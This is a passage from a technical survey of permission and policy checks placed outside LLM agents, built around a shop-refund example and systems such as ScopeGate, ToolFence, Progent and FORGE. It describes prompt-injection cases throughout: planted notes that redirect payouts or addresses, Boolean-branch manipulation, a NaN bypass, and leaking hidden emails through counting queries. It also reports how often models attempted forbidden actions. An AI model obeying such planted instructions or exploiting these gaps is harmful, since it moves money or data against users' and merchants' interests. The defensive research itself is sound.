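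Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated attacks that need only a false Boolean. Their program repeatedly queries a quarantined model about the page, for example whether a cookie notice is visible, and uses the answer to choose a branch. An attacker can make part of a page look like something else, which sends the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. The agent can then end up on a malicious website even though every step it takes is in the plan.

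FIDES, another system that tracks the origin of values, has an optional exception for Booleans and short lists of choices, on the grounds that they can have only limited influence. According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES's own evaluation left the exception off. Limited influence may be harmless when a Boolean determines the wording of a reply, but the limit is much less reassuring when the Boolean determines whether the agent makes a payment.

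### Limiting information and deciding who may act

These designs treat the user's request as trusted and protect the user from other people's text. But the shop also needs protection from its users. If Ana types "refund $4,000 on B-2002" herself, CaMeL's planner can write that call. Both arguments come from the user, so a policy that only blocks values from emails would let the refund through. The shop could add a policy that looks up who owns B-2002, but that policy would be an authorisation check, and it would work just as well without any record of where the values came from.

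A design can also pass an information-flow test even though the agent does something unauthorised. In another of Dongol's cases, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger's email contains an instruction to send the calendar but no request for a meeting, and the agent obeys. Under Dongol's criterion, this counts as secure because the stranger could have obtained the same calendar by asking for a meeting. Dongol notes that the agent has nevertheless violated its authorisation for the task.

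*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats authorising a call and restricting the data that reaches the model as separate tasks for the software around an agent. In the shop, the three labels can keep a planted sentence from reaching the acting model, while code at the payment step checks whether Ana may have the money.

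## Audits and tests of authorisation checks outside the model

Many developers build agents with a *framework*, a library that runs the functions a model calls and returns the results to the model. If the framework runs calls without checking whether the caller may make them, every agent built with it will too, unless its developer adds a check.

### What frameworks do by default

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, the independent researcher David Mellafe Zuvic looked for a per-call check that refuses the call if anything goes wrong. He examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. None of the frameworks has such a check by default.

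LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe toolkit all limit which functions an agent can call. LangChain looks up the function's name in a dictionary, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs the function. LlamaIndex works similarly. The Stripe toolkit lets developers list the allowed actions and use a restricted key, a credential that covers only some of Stripe's operations. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model has written. The shop could choose a key that rules out new subscriptions, but a $4,000 refund on B-2002 would still go through like any other.

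These findings concern defaults in particular versions of the code. Developers can add human approval to LangChain or write it into a LlamaIndex function, but the audit doesn't measure how many do. It also doesn't cover the internals of Stripe's remote server. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of agents that pass work to other agents, independently reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph.

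Mellafe Zuvic also used a mock payment system to demonstrate the problem. He fixed the model's output to a call that moves a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran it. Because he wrote the call himself, the demonstration doesn't show how often a model would produce one. He cites his own sandbox tests of 27 models for that, in which the injected text presented the forbidden action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time and the 15 flagship models 18.9%. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. A shop with thousands of customers might well choose a cheaper model, and would then need a check outside the model more.

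### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that decides on each call without using a model. It has five stages:

1. *Scope*: the policy must list the function.
2. *Authorisation*: each restricted argument must have a value from a list of permitted ones.
3. *Money*: the amount must lie between zero and a ceiling.
4. *Idempotency*: a function that changes something must come with a key that identifies the operation, so that other software can recognise a repeat.
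5. *Default denial*: ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error in the check.

The developer writes the lists and limits, and no model's output may influence them.

An early version of ScopeGate accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount. The comparison "NaN is greater than the ceiling" evaluates to false, so a check that only rejects amounts above the ceiling lets NaN through. The current version requires a finite number within the permitted range.

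ScopeGate blocked all 48 calls in a set designed to evade it, for example with invisible characters or look-alike letters. Mellafe Zuvic then gave a GLM-5.2 model 40 attempts and told it the reason for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. ScopeGate also blocked all ten unauthorised payouts from Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, and allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test.

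ScopeGate predictably blocked the payouts, because the list contained a single account and rewording a request can't add another. The tests are more useful for finding bugs like the NaN one. Ten legitimate calls are far too few to measure how often ScopeGate would obstruct honest customers. If it wrongly refused one legitimate call in five, all ten would still pass about 11% of the time. The same person designed the check, the attacks and the tests.

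The shop couldn't use ScopeGate's published rules unchanged. The rules combine a list of permitted values for each argument with one upper limit per function, so they can't check each refund against the price of its order. The idempotency stage also checks only that a key is present, so other software has to detect repeated keys.

### The order of rules in the Claude Agent SDK

Anthropic's library for building agents has more places for a check, and their order matters. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, a call can pass through six steps:

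1. *Hooks*, functions that the developer writes, can deny the call.
2. Deny rules block any call they match.
3. Ask rules send a call to `canUseTool`, another function that the developer writes, for a decision.
4. The permission mode may approve the call.
5. Allow rules approve any call they match.
6. `canUseTool` decides on whatever is left.

Suppose the shop's developer puts the ownership check in `canUseTool`, and it works in testing. Later, someone adds `issue_refund` to the allowed tools, perhaps thinking that an agent needs permission to use its own functions. Step 5 now approves every refund, so the ownership check never runs. The TypeScript version of the library prints a warning about this mistake but doesn't block the call, and it prints no warning when the allow rule comes from a settings file.

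Anthropic recommends using a `PreToolUse` hook to check calls that would otherwise be approved automatically. The hook runs before the other steps, and its denial holds even in `bypassPermissions` mode. If the hook approves a call, the library still applies the deny and ask rules afterwards.

The SDK's default is safer than the ones Mellafe Zuvic found. In default mode, the SDK denies a call that needs approval if nothing approves it. For an agent that runs unattended, `dontAsk` mode turns every request for approval into a denial. Some calls, including read-only shell commands, don't need approval in either mode. The SDK also has no access to the shop's order records, so the developer must still write the code that looks up who owns B-2002.

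### The $4,000 refund, step by step

The shop's check might look like this in outline:

```
decide(session, call):
    deny unless call.name is in session.functions
    order = look up call.order_id
    deny unless order exists and order.owner == session.customer
    lock order
    left = order.price - order.refunds_paid - order.refunds_pending
    deny unless 0 < call.amount <= left
    add call.amount to order.refunds_pending
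    allow

on any error: deny
in every case: release the lock and log the decision
```

Suppose the model returns a call to refund $4,000 on B-2002 during Ana's conversation. The host takes her identity from the login session, not from the call. Ana's session is allowed to call `issue_refund` and B-2002 exists, but the host refuses the call because B-2002 belongs to someone else. The limit on the amount wouldn't have stopped the refund, since the owner paid $4,000.

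The same code gives different answers to other calls:

| Call | Caller | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 4000 on B-2002 | Ana | Deny: not her order |
| Refund 4000 on B-2002 | Its owner | Allow |
| Refund 400 on A-1001 | Ana | Deny: more than she paid |
| Refund −40 on A-1001 | Ana | Deny: not above zero |
| Refund 40 on A-1001 again | Ana | Deny: nothing left to refund |
| Refund 40 on A-1001 while the order database is down | Ana | Deny: error |

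The lock makes the host finish one decision about an order before it starts another, so calls from two chat windows can't both be approved for the same $40. If the payment service doesn't respond, the $40 stays pending until the shop finds out whether the money was sent.

A running total can't catch every duplicate. Suppose the shop owes Ana $15 for a scratched item in A-1001 and the host sends the refund twice. The total is $30, still below $40. To prevent this, the host can give each approved refund an identifier and reuse that identifier whenever it resends the request. The payment service then ignores any request whose identifier it has already processed.

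The log should record the time, the customer, the conversation, the arguments, the decision and the rule behind it. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's action to the person who delegated it and contest it afterwards, which would be hard without such a record. The log should also include refusals, because twenty refused refunds on other people's orders in one evening would suggest an attack, even though no money had moved.

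The host must also reply to the model. A reply such as "B-2002 belongs to another customer" would confirm to Ana that the order exists. Millstone and colleagues avoid such leaks by returning only a general failure message, but this gives an honest agent no help in correcting its mistake.

### Wrong functions and wrong arguments

Tool filtering can stop some calls that an ownership check would allow. Suppose the shop has another function, `change_address`, that lets customers redirect their own orders. During a refund conversation, the agent reads a planted note with instructions to send A-1001 to a stranger's house. The order is Ana's, so the ownership check passes. The host would have blocked the call if it had left `change_address` out of refund conversations and refused calls to unlisted functions.

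| Call in Ana's refund conversation | Tool filtering | Ownership and amount check |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 4000 on B-2002 | Allows | Blocks |
| Send A-1001 to a stranger | Blocks | Allows |
| Refund 40 on A-1001, when she only asked where it was | Allows | Allows |

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) sorted the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark by whether they needed a function that the user's task didn't. In 524 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, the attack needed at least one such function. In another 85, it needed only the same functions with different arguments, such as another recipient. This second kind was especially common in banking, where it made up 42 of the 144 pairings.

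A filter that limited the agent to the functions its task required reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-max from 21.2% to 1.5%. Attacks that reused a permitted function succeeded noticeably more often than the others. The filter also removed functions that agents needed, and the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 66.3% to 48.3%.

### Policies that a model writes for each task

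ToolFence is designed to catch calls that use the wrong function or the wrong arguments, while letting agents finish more of their work. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, the permission covers one use of the payment function, with an amount of exactly 100 and a recipient that comes from that bill. Ordinary code compares each call with the permissions. If a planted instruction changes the recipient, the code refuses the call even though the function and the amount are right.

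When an agent needs a function that the list left out, ToolFence denies the call and has another model review whether the user's request justifies a new permission. On a different benchmark, agents using Llama 3.3 70B completed 44.3% of tasks under attack with the full system and 35.8% without these reviews. Keeping the reviews but removing the checks on arguments raised the rate of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%.

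On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a timed subset, runs with ToolFence averaged 10.3 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds undefended and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. ToolFence was much less effective against attacks that spread their instructions over many records and unfold over a long task, reducing their success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%. This was the best result among the defences tested, but the remaining risk would still be too high for a shop.

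In a separate test of 551 proposed calls, ToolFence's full set of rules let through five unauthorised ones. All five came from one AgentDojo task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that checking where a value came from can't catch this. Like CaMeL, ToolFence could therefore permit the refund on B-2002 if Ana asked for it herself, unless the shop supplied a rule about ownership.

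*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model to write the policy and to change it as the agent learns more. It checks each finished call against the policy's rules, which are written in JSON Schema, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It returns the reason for a refusal so that the agent can try something else.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

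A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change takes effect without approval only if every call the new policy allows was already allowed under the old one. A *solver*, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all hold together, compares the two policies. Suppose the current policy allows refunds on A-1001 and A-1002. A change that leaves only A-1001 takes effect immediately, but a change that adds B-2002 needs approval. So even if an injected instruction causes the policy-writing model to add B-2002, that change can't take effect without approval.

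With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful. But in these tests the system approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee did not help stop attacks. The low rates depended instead on the model writing sensible policies. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which was set before the agent read any untrusted text. With that policy alone, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time.

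Like ToolFence, Progent assumes the user is honest, but people can give it fixed rules that the model's policy can't override. The shop would have to include its ownership rule among them.

### Policies that people write in advance

Millstone and colleagues, at the data company Redpanda, have people set the policy. In their method, *out-of-band policy enforcement*, the agent can't change the policy or choose which one applies. The data's owner sets limits on what any agent may do, and each agent's developer can tighten those limits but not loosen them. In the shop, the payments team could limit refunds to the caller's own orders, and a developer building a returns agent couldn't undo that rule by mistake.

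The software can also narrow a query before it reaches the database, and remove records or fields from the result before the model reads them. The shop could use this to strip gift messages from order records, so that an instruction planted in a message never reaches the agent.

Millstone and colleagues tested four Claude and GPT models on 71 tasks with mock versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A run failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer or a forbidden change went through. The failure rate was 57.6% when the agents had only written rules in their prompts and 0.2% when the enforcement software was added.

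Most of those failures involved reading protected data. With only a prompt, protected data reached the model in 52.1% of runs, and a forbidden change went through in 5.5%. The software reduced both rates to zero. Refunds are changes, so the 5.5% rate is the better guide to them, and the benefit there is probably smaller than the headline figure.

The share of runs in which the agent did what the user asked, as graded by a model, fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of that drop was intentional, because twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy denied or held for approval, and the grading counted the blocked work as unfinished. On the five tasks that the software should have left alone, agents succeeded in 90.0% of runs, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often the software would obstruct ordinary work. The software makes no extra model calls, but Millstone and colleagues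 don't establish how much delay it adds.

Some rules depend on what happened before a call. For example, an email to an outsider may be harmless if the agent wrote it from a public document, but dangerous if the agent had also read a secret file and a stranger's message. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record which earlier events may have influenced each call and apply rules to that history. Their system is called FORGE, and an earlier version had the name PCAS. People write the rules in Datalog, a language for database queries, or have FORGE translate them from plain language. This one covers the email:

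`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

One rule blocks any action that sends something outside, was influenced by untrusted input, and depends on sensitive data. Further rules pass these labels along, so if a message depends on a tainted document, the message and anything that depends on it are tainted too.

The shop could write a similar rule for its policy of offering either a refund or a replacement:

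`Deny(a) :- Refund(a, order), Replaced(order).`

This rule works only if FORGE has the right facts. If the warehouse sends a replacement without recording it, the refund will go through as well. In FORGE, a rule that denies a call overrides one that allows it. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default chosen by the developer, which should be denial for refunds.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models, with no violations in the runs PCAS monitored. The 93% presumably measures something stricter than the absence of violations, such as finishing the task within the policy. Palumbo and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, FORGE stopped attacks about as well as systems that track information flow, while agents completed substantially more tasks.

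| | ToolFence | Progent | Out-of-band enforcement | FORGE (earlier PCAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | A model, from the user's request | A model, from the user's request, plus fixed rules from people | The data's owner; the agent's developer can narrow it | People, sometimes with automatic translation |
| What it checks | Function, source of arguments, stage of the task, number of uses | Function and arguments | Operation, records and fields, in requests and results | The call and the events that led to it |
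| Security result | Attacks: 21.2% to 0% | Attacks: 39.9% to 1.0% | Failed runs: 57.6% to 0.2% | Compliance: 48% to 93% |
| Effect on tasks | 66.3% to 64.3% completed | About the same | 79.1% to 60.9% fulfilled | More completed than with information-flow control |
| Added delay | 63% in a timed subset | Extra model calls to write and update the policy | No extra model calls; delay not established | No model call needed for the check itself |

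These figures can't be used to rank the designs, because each team tested its own system with different models, and the undefended agents had very different failure rates. An independent test of all four on the same tasks would be much more informative.

### Many permitted calls together

In their review of authorisation for agents, Surapani and colleagues name two main gaps: enforcement at the moment of the call, and limits on the combined effect of permitted actions.

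Suppose someone plants a note in 1,000 orders telling the agent to refund $40, and every order cost at least that much. The shop's check allows every refund because each goes to the right customer and stays within the price paid, so the shop loses $40,000. A daily limit on total refunds would reduce the damage, but all servers must share one running total, and the host must lock it, just as it must lock each order. Without that lock, if two servers each read a total of $1,970 against a limit of $2,000, both will approve a $30 refund and take the total to $2,030.

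The designs above cover this only partly. ToolFence limits how often an agent may use a permission within one task, which wouldn't restrict refunds across 1,000 conversations. Progent's rules apply to the arguments of a single call. Millstone and colleagues designed a rule for cumulative totals, but their released software doesn't run it. They note that another system, Dogwood, can evaluate totals over a period.

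An agent can also combine permitted reads to learn data it isn't allowed to see. In one of Millstone and colleagues' tests, the software hid customers' email addresses from the agent but still let it filter records by address. The agent asked how many addresses contained certain text and got two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". These counts revealed parts of the hidden addresses. Possible defences include rounding the counts or limiting the number of queries, but Millstone and colleagues didn't test either.

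### The main objections

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Mistakes are also easy to make in Anthropic's library, where a rule in the form `Write(path)` matches no call, though it looks as if it controls writing to a file. The correct form is `Edit(path)`. Even a correct rule that protects a folder doesn't stop a script that the agent runs from writing there.

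A shop that lets customers request refunds on its website should already have code that checks ownership and price. It can start with the few functions that move money or delete data and add others later. Filtering function results takes more work because the software has to find each sensitive field. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers described the structure of their output.

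Having a model write the policy saves work, but the model can get it wrong. *Extending the Formalism* warns that Progent may loosen its restrictions in response to a malicious tool result. Progent's approval step addresses this if the approver refuses bad expansions of the agent's permissions.

Permission requests depend on people paying attention, but Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's experience that users accept the vast majority of them. Letting code settle the clear cases reduces the number of requests. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval, although no real users took part. Millstone and colleagues suggest treating a growing number of requests as a sign that the policy needs revising.

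ToolFence avoids human fatigue by using a model as its reviewer. But an attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and Li and colleagues found that the reviewer may then approve overly broad permissions.

A permitted call can also be unwise. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a planted review that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. The shop's check would likewise allow a $40 refund that Ana hadn't asked for.

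To reduce such mistakes, the shop could ask her to confirm each refund, or wait an hour before paying and email her a link to cancel.
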